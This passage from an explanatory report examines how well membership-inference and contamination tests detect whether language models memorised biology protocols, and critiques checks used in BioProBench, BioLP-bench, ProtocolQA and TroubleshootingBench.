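The signal seems to be weak because the models were trained on each text only about once, among hundreds of billions of tokens, and because the non-members shared many phrases with the training data. In a separate set of models trained on the same data for up to 14 passes, the attacks worked better with each additional pass. A protocol copied across many sites might be easier to detect for the same reason.

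Boilerplate is likely to make the second problem worse for protocols. Testing a full page of a paper instead of its first 200 words might help, since the scores would be based on more tokens. Until someone measures whether it does, a tester should assume that these scores do little better than guessing on a single protocol.

The reference score did best, but it depended heavily on the choice of reference model. For the largest Pythia model, eight candidate reference models gave AUCs from 0.498 to 0.559 on biomedical papers. The best was a StableLM model whose training data overlapped with the Pile, and it worked much worse as a reference for OLMo models. Averaging the scores from all the candidates didn't help.

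### Comparison texts that are too unusual

Duan and colleagues then repeated the test using only non-members that had at most 20% of their 7-grams in the training data. Biomedical papers averaged about 40%. The table shows how this restriction changed the AUC for the largest model.

| Score | Ordinary non-members | Low-overlap non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Compressed size | 0.506 | 0.772 |
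| Reference model | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| Neighbours | 0.497 | 0.737 |
| Min-K% | 0.512 | 0.792 |

The model and the members were the same as before, so the attacks hadn't become better at detecting training data. Their results improved only because the new non-members were harder to predict. A tester who used published protocols as members, and unusual procedures or notes in a private shorthand as non-members, could get the same impressive result without detecting any memorization.

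The reference score improved least, probably because unusual papers were hard for the reference model too. So if the plain loss separates two groups of protocols well but the reference score hardly does, the comparison protocols may just be unusual. This check can fail if the reference model trained on the comparison protocols, because predicting them unusually well would widen the gap between the two groups' reference scores.

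Removing near-duplicates can produce the same bias by accident. Before the main test, the researchers dropped any non-member that shared more than 80% of its 13-grams with the training data. Computer code is so repetitive that few typical files remained, and one of those left was Burmese news text. Code also had by far the highest AUC, up to 0.72. A similar filter would remove ordinary protocols and keep the most unusual ones, so the false positive rate measured on the remaining protocols would understate the rate for ordinary ones.

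### Edited copies

Duan and colleagues also edited members drawn from preprints, Wikipedia articles and online discussions, then tested them again. In one version, they replaced a single token with a random one. At a cutoff that flagged 10% of true non-members, the plain loss score flagged none of these edited members, and the reference score flagged less than 1%. When GPT-4 paraphrased the members, both scores flagged between 0.2% and 1.7% at the same cutoff. The edited texts therefore looked less like training data than true non-members did.

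The random token is an extreme test for a protocol, because changing a 30-minute spin to 20 minutes would lower the probability a model assigns to the sentence far less than inserting an unrelated word would. The paraphrases are closer to what laboratories do when they rewrite a protocol in their own style, and they caused nearly as many misses. If a test item is a reworded version of a published protocol, the tester can't use the item's score to rule out that the source was in the training data, and should score the published wording as well.

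*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes exact membership as a blurred target, partly for this reason. It proposes a score that corrects for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The correction addresses uncertainty about the next token, but it doesn't settle whether an adapted protocol should count as a member.

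### Newer texts give themselves away

Many earlier studies reported much higher AUCs than Duan and colleagues, often about 0.8. These studies typically took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. This guarantees that the model was not trained on the non-members, but it also makes the two groups differ in date.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much a text's date can reveal about whether it was in the training data. On eight published test sets, their "blind" classifiers, which look only at the text and never query the model, did better than the best reported attack. On WikiMIA, a set of older and newer Wikipedia articles, the best attack identified 43.2% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while a classifier that only checked which words were present identified 94.7%.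 A classifier that only looked for dates in the articles identified 52.3%.

Narrowing the gap in dates didn't fully remove the problem. One test set compared preprints from February 2023 with those from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a file label from a conference with a deadline that month. At a 1% false positive rate, a blind classifier identified 2.7% of members, and the best attack identified 2.5%.

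Maini and colleagues replaced the older articles in WikiMIA with older Wikipedia articles that the Pile's makers had held back from training, so neither the older nor the newer articles were training data. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.7, scoring the older articles as more likely to be training data.

Protocols also contain clues to their age, such as the names of kits, instruments and software versions. A new kit name would raise the loss on a recent protocol even if the model knew the procedure well, and Min-K% would concentrate on those tokens. Before running any attack, a tester should train a blind classifier on the same two groups of protocols. If the classifier can separate the groups, a membership score that also separates them is weak evidence of training.

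Using newer protocols for comparison can also make the false positive rate look lower than it is, in overlap tests and other membership tests. Duan and colleagues chose cutoffs that flagged 1% of newer Wikipedia articles, then applied them to unseen articles from the same period as the members. The actual false positive rate was between 7.5% and 10.3%, depending on the attack.

### Training the missing models

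Weak results might only mean that the attacks were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this with the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which replaces the estimates above with direct measurements. The researchers trained many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web texts, so that for any text about half the models had trained on it and half hadn't. They then compared how well each group's losses explained the loss of the model under test:

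$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\text{observed loss} \mid x \text{ in the training data})}{p(\text{observed loss} \mid x \text{ not in the training data})}$$

The project required more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models per attack and a single pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on model size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference.

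LiRA would handle the invented boilerplate protocol correctly. Models would have losses near 0.9 whether or not they trained on it, because the rest of the data contains the same steps. The likelihood ratio would be about 1, which is no evidence either way. A strong attack can therefore avoid the false alarm that plain loss would raise, but it can't detect membership when training on a text leaves no signal.

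Of the 1,000 texts ranked most likely to be members for one model, 713 had been in its training data and 287 had not. Half the pool had been in the training data, so a place in this top group multiplied the odds of membership by about 2.5. None of the 713 was practical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing in the model's output.

For many texts, the membership verdict could also flip if the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order. Longer texts and texts from late in training tended to be easier to detect. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC for one model from 0.573 to 0.797. But in a smaller experiment, a second pass raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.744 without a clear gain at low false positive rates, so a higher AUC doesn't always make flags more reliable.

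The models in these experiments were small, so the results don't set a limit for current systems. An outside tester also couldn't run the attack on a commercial model, because it would require training over a hundred comparable models on similar data.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* reports that membership inference is often ineffective on the main training data of large models but considerably more successful on data used for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training after the main one. If a developer had fine-tuned a model on a protocol collection, these scores would have a better chance of showing it.

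### Pooling many protocols

A membership signal too weak to show whether a model was trained on one protocol may be enough when combined across a thousand. Maini and colleagues call testing a whole set this way dataset inference. They take a suspect set and a comparison set that the model can't have been trained on, and compute 52 membership scores for every text. They fit a simple linear model on half of the texts to find which scores separate the two sets, then run a statistical test to check whether the combined score also separates them on the other half.

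With 1,000 texts from each set, the method distinguished training from held-out texts in all 20 tested parts of the Pile, at a p-value below 0.1. It raised no false alarms when comparing two held-out sets. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough.

The arithmetic shows why numbers help. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.56 corresponds to a gap of about 0.21 standard deviations between members and non-members. The expected result of comparing two groups of n texts, measured in standard errors, is

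$$z = 0.21\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

With 100 texts in each group this is 1.5, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 it is 4.8, which almost certainly isn't.

Boilerplate that is equally common in both sets lowers their average loss by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining problems are that protocols come in families and that the two sets may not match.

The formula treats each text as independent evidence, but twenty protocols from the same kit manual are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Suppose 1,000 protocols come in families of 20, each family is entirely in one set, and the scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 protocols then provide only as much evidence as about 95 independent ones, and the expected result falls from 4.8 to 1.5 standard errors. Keeping each family together when splitting the texts for training and testing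 would also stop the linear model from learning to recognize the manual instead of membership.

Pooling scores also magnifies any mismatch between the sets, which can produce a false positive. If the suspect protocols contain slightly more boilerplate, enough to shift their scores by 0.1 standard deviations, then with 1,000 protocols per set the expected difference between the sets is 2.2 standard errors, even if the model saw none of them. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found this kind of error with blog posts, where small differences in topic between unseen posts were enough to cause many false positives.

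Maini and colleagues suggest that authors use unpublished drafts as the comparison set. A laboratory could do the same with its protocols, but the ones it published are probably tidier and more standard than the ones it kept, and a test could mistake that difference in style for evidence that the model was trained on the published versions. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) offers a better design, though it works only for protocols that are not yet public. A protocol's author rewords it several times, publishes one version and keeps the others private, so that the published and private versions describe the same procedure with the same quantities.

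*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested dataset methods on 25 models under more realistic conditions, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. On sets of 2,000 texts from the Pile, the method of Maini and colleagues was right in 28 of 32 cases when the comparison set was a close match. All four errors were missed detections on web pages. In later tests where the sets differed, the method raised false alarms. A variant that writes its own comparison texts, so that unpublished ones aren't needed, was right in only 12 of the 32 cases because 2,000 texts were too few to train a small model to write convincing ones.

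### CoDeC and shared steps

A newer method does without a comparison set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. It measures the model's average log probability for a text on its own, then again with another text from the same collection placed before it. The score is the share of the N texts for which the extra text made the prediction worse:

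$$S = \frac{\text{number of texts that became harder to predict}}{N}$$

For an unseen collection, an example usually helps because it shows the model the typical format and vocabulary. A model that trained on the collection has already learned these, and the example may interfere with what the model has memorized. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and anything in between as unclear. About 100 texts are enough for a stable score.

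In its main test, CoDeC separated training collections from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for plain loss and 89.6% for the zlib score. The training collections included PubMed Central. But this AUC measures how well CoDeC ranks whole collections, not single texts, and the unseen collections were newer and often of a different kind, such as mathematics problems, product reviews and a computer log file. Zarzecki and colleagues gave CoDeC a harder task, with training and held-out texts from the same parts of the Pile. It flagged both groups as training data every time, so half of its 32 verdicts were wrong.

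Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove membership, because training on closely related text can also produce one. After they fine-tuned a model on some questions from a well-known exam-style test, unseen questions from the same test also got high scores. For protocols, a high score could therefore mean that the model had trained on many protocols from the same website, but none of those in the test.

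Shared steps can also lower the score. When every text in a collection was the same, the score was 0% whether or not the model had trained on it, because the example already contained the answer. This effect required extreme repetition, since 8 different texts repeated 16 times each barely changed the score. Protocols from one kit manual fall between these cases. If one protocol contains the wash step of the next, it will make that step easier to predict and may hide contamination. Choosing examples of different procedures would reduce the effect, though unrelated examples can raise the score by acting as noise.

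Scores also depend on the type of model. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored over 99% on every collection, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing plain text. Within model families, larger models tended to score slightly lower. A tester should therefore compare several similar models on the same protocols, as Zawalski and colleagues recommend, and look for one whose score stands out.

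### When the provider returns no probabilities

The six scores all need the probability of each token in the protocol, as do LiRA, standard dataset inference and CoDeC, so none of them can be computed from text output alone. A service that reports probabilities only for the tokens its model generates isn't enough, because the tester needs them for a text that someone else wrote. Min-K%++ also needs the probabilities of all the other tokens the model could have chosen at each position.

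In principle, a tester could estimate token probabilities by requesting the next token many times. A token with a probability of 0.01 appears about once in 100 requests, so even a rough estimate for all 641 tokens of an average *BioPlanner* protocol would take over 64,000 requests. Rarer tokens, which provide most of the evidence, would take many more.

Some tests, such as the N-Gram Coverage Attack, work with text alone. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) proposes another, based on quiz questions. For a protocol, the questions would have to cover distinctive spans, since any competent model can name the salt used in an ethanol precipitation. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a text-only test for whole collections, but it may fail if the developer trained on less than half of the collection.

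*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) presents CatShift, which requires a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of a collection and measures how much its answers on the rest change. They change more if the collection was in the original training data. Fine-tuning on protocols could also change the answers by teaching the model a website's format, so the tester would need to repeat the procedure with protocols in the same format that the model was not trained on.

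## Changing the numbers and the wording: the check in BioProBench

A tester who sees only a model's text output can still ask the same question about the published version of a protocol and an altered one. If the model does worse on the altered version, its answers may have depended on memory of the original. BioProBench, which presents a large set of protocol tasks, reports a check of this kind and concludes that the tested models were reasoning rather than remembering.

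Comparing scores is safer than comparing losses, because an edited training text can look less like training data than a text the model never saw. But scores also fall when the changes make a question harder, and some kinds of memory help just as much with the altered version.

### Difficulty and memory in one number

Let b_o and b_a be the scores a model would get on the original and altered versions if it had never trained on the source protocol. Let g_o and g_a be the points that memory adds to each. The drop is then

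$$\text{drop} = (b_o + g_o) - (b_a + g_a) = (b_o - b_a) + (g_o - g_a)$$

The first bracket is the change in difficulty, and the second is the help from memory that the alteration removed. Testers want to measure the second but can observe only the sum. If clumsy new wording lowers every model's score by 6 points, the drop is 6 points even with no memorization. If memory adds 20 points on both versions and they are equally hard, the drop is zero.

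Altering comparison protocols in the same way gives an estimate of the first bracket. Suppose scores fall by 8 points on published protocols and by 6 on comparison protocols. The 2-point difference is then the estimated effect of memory. If each group has 200 questions and a fifth of the answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error of that difference is about 4.4 points, so it could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 3,900 questions per group. Looking at which wrong answers the model gives usually takes less work.

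### Rewording, recalculating and reordering

Three kinds of alteration test different things.

| Alteration | Example from DNA precipitation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Air-dry the pellet for 15 minutes" becomes "Leave the pellet to dry in air for 15 minutes" | Stays the same |
| Changing a quantity | The starting volume rises from 200 to 300 µL | Changes wherever a later step depends on it |
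| Reordering | The user makes the 70% ethanol before cooling the centrifuge, instead of after | Stays the same |

Rewording a protocol tests whether the model depends on the original sentences. The new version must mean exactly the same thing, which is hard to achieve. For example, replacing "full speed" with "12,000 g" adds a number that may be wrong for the reader's centrifuge. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that small changes in wording or meaning can change verdicts on contamination. A tester should therefore use several rewordings of each protocol and have a scientist check them.

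Changing a quantity tests whether the model can carry a new value through the procedure. Suppose the source protocol starts with 200 µL of DNA solution and adds a tenth of a volume of salt, making 220 µL. It then adds 2.5 times that volume of ethanol, or 550 µL. The tester changes the starting volume to 300 µL, keeps the two ratios, removes the calculated amounts and asks how much ethanol to add. The right answer is 825 µL. A model that answers 550 may be repeating the source, while one that answers 750 has probably left out the salt. If the starting volume is 400 µL, the ethanol comes to 1,100 µL and the total to 1,540 µL, which no longer fits in a 1.5 mL tube, so a good answer would divide the sample between two tubes.

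If the tester leaves the old 550 µL in the text, the task becomes spotting a contradiction. Li and colleagues plant such errors in LabCompiler's test set, for instance a step that uses reagents for a different number of samples than were prepared earlier. A careful reader can find that error by comparing two steps, without knowing the source or much biology.

Wrong answers on such tasks don't have to come from memory, because adapting a protocol is hard for current models. When Sivakumar and colleagues tested nine models on 149 adaptation tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. A model that does well on the original and badly on a version with new quantities may simply be poor at adapting protocols. An answer of exactly 550 µL is better evidence of memory than an arbitrary wrong answer.

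Reordering works only for steps that don't depend on each other. For example, the user can cool the centrifuge before or after making the wash, but can't wash the pellet before spinning the tube. If a model labels a harmless new order as a mistake, it may have memorized the source's order, or it may have learned the order most authors use. BioProBench includes tasks in which models put steps in order. A test of this type that accepts only the published order rewards memorization and penalizes a model that finds another workable order.

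### What BioProBench changed

*BioProBench* turns 27,000 protocols written by people into more than 550,000 tasks. The 10 models tested scored high on general comprehension but much lower on tasks that required deep reasoning, exact quantities or attention to safety.

A model could have done well on BioProBench's comprehension tasks by remembering the protocols, so the January 2026 version of the paper describes a check for contamination. The researchers changed numbers in the protocol text that accompanied the questions. Question-answering scores stayed stable, so they inferred that the models were reasoning from the supplied text rather than from memory.

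The result supports a narrow version of that claim, which is that recalled numbers probably did little to raise the scores on the questions the check covered. If the models had ignored the text and repeated the original numbers from memory, their scores would have fallen on every question about a changed number.

But stable scores are almost no evidence of whether the models had memorized the protocols. Suppose the drying time for a pellet is 15 minutes in the source and 10 in the altered text, and the question asks for the drying time. A model can read the answer in the text whether or not it has memorized the source. For illustration, suppose models answer 10 in 95% of such cases when they have memorized the source and in 98% when they haven't. An answer of 10 then multiplies the odds of memorization by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, which lowers a 50% probability to 49%.

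An average can also hide a few errors. If a fifth of the questions depend on a changed number, and the model gives the original number in a tenth of those, its score falls by only 2 percentage points, which most readers would call stable. Counting how often the models gave the original number would be more informative than the average and would need no extra runs.

The inference is weakest for protocol writing, another BioProBench task, because the model gets no source text that could override what it memorized. The same model could answer 10 minutes when the altered text says 10, but write the original 15 minutes when asked to write the protocol from its title. The tester can only detect this by prompting the model without the text.

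The check also applies only to the models tested. The researchers offer the collection for both training and testing, so later models may learn from the protocols and the questions. Anyone who reports a score for a newer model would have to repeat the check.

### Twenty-eight minutes

A better version of the check starts with a number that few other authors would have chosen. For example, a source protocol might say to spin the DNA for 28 minutes, where the convention is 30. The tester would change the time to 45 minutes in the supplied text and ask a question that depends on it, such as when the tube will be ready.

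| Time the model uses | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | It followed the supplied text, and may or may not remember the source |
| 30 minutes | It fell back on standard practice |
| 28 minutes | It remembers the source or a copy |
| Any other time | It misread the text or made a slip |

An answer of 30 shows only that the model has learned boilerplate, which it could have done without seeing this source. But a tester who scores answers only as right or wrong might count both 30 and 28 as memorization, because both lower the score on the altered version.

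Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 28 in 10% of trials if it has memorized the source and in 0.1% if it hasn't. One such answer raises a 50% probability of memorization to 99%. If the number in the source were 30, the rates of answering 30 might be 12% and 8%, and that answer would raise the probability only to 60%.

The tester should therefore alter only quantities for which the source's value differs from the conventional one, choose a new value that differs from both, and count outputs that revert to the source's value separately from those that revert to the conventional one.

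The new value has to be workable, because a model may reasonably "correct" a spin of 450 minutes. The rest of the text also must not state or imply the old value. If a later step still gives a total of 58 minutes for a 30-minute chill and the spin, a model can calculate the original spin time of 28 minutes.

To measure false alarms, the tester can add a decoy, a value as unusual as the source's and equally far from the conventional one. If the source gives 28 minutes and the convention is 30, the decoy could be 32. If a model reverts to the source's value 12 times over 200 protocols and gives the decoy once, chance would explain perhaps one of the 12. If it gave the decoy 10 times, the tester would conclude that the model often gives unusual numbers near the convention.

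The test is much better at confirming memorization than at ruling it out. With the rates above, a single trial without a 28 lowers a 50% probability of memorization only to about 47%. Testing many protocols gives stronger evidence. If a model had memorized 50 protocols with unusual values and returned to the original value in each with a probability of 10%, the chance of seeing no returns would be about 0.5%. However, many protocols have no unusual value, so this test can't be used on them.

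*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes similar evidence from programming tests. Recent audits found that in 23% of its attempts, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) stated hidden test requirements it had not been given. Its predecessor never did. The agent also kept following those requirements after the auditors changed the task to contradict them, which is like answering 28 when the text says 45. Hidden requirements are harder to guess than a spin time, so standard practice is a less likely explanation for this result than for most protocol steps.

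### Finding a planted error by remembering the original

Some protocol tests alter the text for a different purpose. *K-Bench* (2026) describes BioLP-bench, which Ivanov introduced in 2024, as a test that measures how well models understand protocols by having them detect inserted errors. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists BioLP-bench among the public tests that Meta used to assess biological and chemical risk.

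As with ProtocolQA, recalling the original is enough to find the error. Suppose the tester shortens the spin in the ethanol precipitation protocol from 30 minutes to 3. A model could find the error by working out that a short spin may leave much of the DNA in the liquid, which the user then throws away. It would get the same marks if it had memorized the page and simply recalled that the 3 should be 30.

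Remembering the original protocol gives a model the answer here, because the question asks what is wrong with the altered text. In the BioProBench check, which asks what the altered text says, the same memory can only mislead the model. A model could therefore pass the BioProBench check by following the text and do well at finding errors by recalling the source, and nobody could tell from either score that it had memorized anything.

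Asking the model to explain the error helps only a little, because the model can find the altered step by comparing it with the memorized text and then explain the error using textbook knowledge about centrifuges.

Adding harmless changes, as BioLP-bench does, is more useful. A model that has memorized the original can then list every change but still has to identify the one that would ruin the experiment. Recall remains a large advantage. If a tester changes five of a protocol's 40 details and only one change is harmful, a random guess among all 40 is right 2.5% of the time, while a guess among the five is right 20% of the time.

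The harmless changes can also test for memorization. If the source says 28 minutes and the tester changes this to the conventional 30, the protocol contains no error, so a model that evaluates the step on its merits has no reason to flag it. If the model says the time should be 28, it has almost certainly memorized the source or a copy. This may be the least ambiguous use of an altered protocol, because standard practice favors 30 and only memorization would lead the model to answer 28.

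Li and colleagues give LabCompiler no list of possible corrections. It has to find and repair the defects while leaving the rest of the protocol intact. If an error was planted, a model could do both by writing out the published version from memory. This wouldn't work for the protocols from iGEM teams, which contain the teams' own mistakes. A model that had memorized one of those pages would have memorized the mistake too, and would need another source for the correction. Naturally occurring errors are harder to collect than planted ones, but a model is much less likely to be able to fix them from memory.

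### Why shuffling a list lowered GPT-4's score

*BioPlanner* reports a large drop in accuracy that probably has nothing to do with memory. When O'Donoghue and colleagues shuffled the list of permitted functions, GPT-4's accuracy at choosing the next step fell from 70.6% to 57.0%, and GPT-3.5's fell from about 65% to 36.1%.

O'Donoghue and colleagues think that scores fell because shuffling the function lists removed a hint about the order of the steps. GPT-4 had generated the lists for the test, roughly in that order, and they were not part of the published protocols. The lower scores alone therefore don't show that the models had memorized the protocols in their original form.

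Their results for whole protocols fit this explanation. Without error feedback, about 92% of the functions GPT-4 chose were correct whether or not the list was shuffled, and shuffling reduced the share of required functions it included only from 90.8% to 87.7%. But the unshuffled list had revealed the order of the functions, and shuffling it raised the error in GPT-4's ordering from 0.396 to 0.722.

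If anything, the drop is slight evidence against memorization, because a model that knew the source well could have put the shuffled functions back in order. Nearly all of the 13.6-point drop probably comes from the change in difficulty, the first bracket in the formula above.

Testers can easily make the same mistake with other alterations. Rewording a protocol can remove a heading that indicated which stage came next, and changing a volume can make an easy calculation harder. A tester should check whether a person who had never seen the source would also find the new version harder.

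### Training on reworded copies

All of these designs assume that a memorized protocol is tied to its published wording or numbers, but training data can also contain the same content in other words. In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that training on reworded test questions raised models' scores on the originals. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters on benchmarks including MMLU (exam questions on a broad range of subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

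Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied a broader category they call semantic duplicates. These are training items that share the logical core of a test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if the wording is quite different. The researchers searched a 1% sample of the main training data for Olmo 3, an open model, and all the data from its later training stages. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests.

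Standard filters missed most of the duplicates the researchers had found. The researchers applied the methods that developers use to remove test items from training data, including searches for shared runs of 13 words or 50 characters. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

Such filters would probably also miss a protocol rewritten sentence by sentence, since it may share no run of 13 words with the source. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can remain after a developer deletes the exact test items.

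Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how training on duplicates affects accuracy. They split each test in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original questions from both halves. MuSR tests reasoning about stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. Each pair in the table gives the accuracy on the half whose duplicates were used in training, then on the other half.

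| Test | Before this training | After exact copies | After semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% |

On MuSR, rewritten questions helped as much as exact copies, and the gain was just as large on questions whose duplicates the model had never seen. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases barely helped, and combining them with other changes lowered the score. The researchers suspect the altered puzzles differed too much from the real ones. The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training data already contained about half of the test. The effect of reworded copies therefore depends heavily on the material, and nobody has measured it for protocols.

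Training on material that was only similar in topic did not produce these gains. This suggests that general exposure to a subject is less of a problem than exposure to a reworded version of the same task. The distinction matters for protocols because almost any two DNA precipitation protocols are similar in topic, although protocols for one procedure may be close enough to count as the same task.

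In a more realistic experiment, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those questions than models trained without the duplicates, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on the other half arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training.

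A model trained this way can pass a paraphrase test. Suppose a clean model answers 50% of questions about a set of protocols correctly, in either the published wording or a new one. A second model, trained on twenty rewritten versions of each protocol, answers 65% correctly in either wording. Its drop is zero, because g_o and g_a are both 15 points. It has seen the content in so many wordings that another one makes no difference. It would pass the test even though contamination accounts for its whole 15-point advantage.

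Training on varied wordings can make a contaminated model look better than a clean one. For example, the clean model might lose 3 points because the new wording is awkward, while the contaminated model loses none because it was trained on many awkward versions. A tester who takes a small drop in score as evidence of reasoning would then prefer the contaminated model.

Changing a quantity can still work in this situation. People who rewrite a protocol usually keep its amounts and times, so twenty rewritten copies would all include 28 minutes, and the model might learn that number better than it would from a single page. The tester could then change the number to 45 and check whether the model changes it back to 28. If each copy has different quantities, as when laboratories adapt a protocol to their own samples, this trace disappears too.

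Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second test from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. If training raised the score on only the first test, the model probably learned something specific to that test. For a protocol test, the second test would need a different format and different source protocols. A held-back half of the same test would not be enough, because on MuSR the model's score rose as much on the held-back half as on the half it had trained on.

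## Unpublished protocols as a comparison group: TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI already reports scores on two protocol tests. ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses well-known published protocols, while TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that scientists wrote down from their own work and that aren't available online. The unpublished protocols are more useful for measuring how often each detection test raises a false alarm than for estimating the effect of memorization, because the scores don't show that memorization explains the difference between them.

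### How OpenAI built the two tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with PhDs in fields such as genetics and microbiology wrote out protocols they had personally used, with exact steps, equipment and reagents. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question introduces a realistic mistake in carrying out the procedure, describes the failed result and asks for the cause or the fix. After review by independent experts, the set had 52 protocols and 156 questions.

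OpenAI adapted the 108 questions in ProtocolQA Open-Ended from a multiple-choice set by the research organization FutureHouse. Each question contains a common published protocol with a glaring error added and a description of what happens in the laboratory, and the model must explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the answer options, so a model cannot pick the most plausible of several fixes.

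A ProtocolQA question about ethanol precipitation might give a protocol that says to add 0.25 volumes of ethanol. No pellet forms, and the answer is to add 2.5 volumes. In a TroubleshootingBench question, the protocol might be sound, but the researcher left the pellet to dry until it cracked, and now the DNA won't dissolve. No web page contains that protocol, although many public guides warn against overdrying DNA.

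OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives scores for both tests.

| | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source protocols | Common and published | Not available online |
| Questions | 108 | 156 |
| Experts who took the test | 19 | 12 |
| Expert baseline (80th percentile) | 54% | 36.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.36% | 48.44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with refusals counted as correct | 45.37% | 63.46% |

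Astra therefore scores above the expert baseline on the unpublished protocols and below it on the published ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2, which followed in November, did slightly worse than Astra on the group of biology tests that includes these two.

The two expert baselines may not be comparable. OpenAI now describes the 54% as an 80th-percentile score, but its earlier system cards call the same figure a "consensus expert baseline". For a different test, OpenAI defines a consensus score as the score of the experts' most common answers, which can easily be higher than most of the experts' individual scores. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) also gives a median expert score of 42% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. Every model in that comparison scored below the median, and Astra now scores about the same as the median expert.

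### Why the gap doesn't measure memorization

Astra scores 7.1 points lower on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench. If its memory of published protocols were the main difference between the two scores, it should score higher on ProtocolQA. Treating the gap as a measure of memorization would imply that remembering a protocol makes it harder to fix errors in that protocol.

Even the size of the gap is uncertain, because Astra refused many more questions on TroubleshootingBench. If it would have gotten every refused TroubleshootingBench question wrong and every refused ProtocolQA question right, the gap shrinks to 3.1 points. Under the opposite assumptions, it grows to 22.1. With only 108 and 156 questions, the gap also has a standard error of about 6 points, and probably more, because three questions about one protocol aren't fully independent.

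The experts' scores are a poor measure of difficulty for a model. The experts may also remember the common published protocols after years of using them, and a microbiologist who gets a question about protein engineering has less to draw on than a model trained on text from both fields. The experts' baseline was 17.6 points lower on TroubleshootingBench, so that set looks harder. But using their scores to correct for difficulty makes the result stranger, since it would imply that memory lowered Astra's score on the published protocols by about 25 points.

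The two benchmarks also differ in how their questions were written, which could affect grading. ProtocolQA Open-Ended takes its reference answers from the correct options of multiple-choice questions. Without the other options, a sensible fix that the question writer never considered might be marked wrong. The TroubleshootingBench experts wrote their questions for short answers from the start, so they had a reason to make each question point to a single cause.

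Because the two benchmarks differ in so many ways, the same pair of scores fits opposite explanations. Astra might have scored 41% on ProtocolQA without remembering any of the protocols, or it might have scored 25% without memory and gained 16 points from recall. TroubleshootingBench can't show which is right, because nobody knows what Astra would score on unpublished protocols of ProtocolQA's difficulty. Recall contributed at most 41 points on the questions Astra answered, because it can't have produced more correct answers than Astra gave.

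TroubleshootingBench also contains familiar text. A scientist who writes down a DNA extraction will include the same washes and spins as everyone else, even though OpenAI calls the benchmark's procedures uncontaminated. The rule about adapted protocols can also let published steps through. If a scientist changes four steps of a published 20-step protocol, the other 16 may still match the publication, and a model could answer a question about one of them by remembering the original.

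A cleaner comparison would keep the question format and change only the publication status. The same experts could write questions about a published and an unpublished protocol for the same technique, and one group of graders could mark all the answers without knowing which protocol was published. OpenAI did something closer to this in computer security. Astra got full marks on a public test built from known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected contamination because the model had solved one task by recalling a different known flaw. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The newer flaws may differ in difficulty, but the task and scoring are similar.

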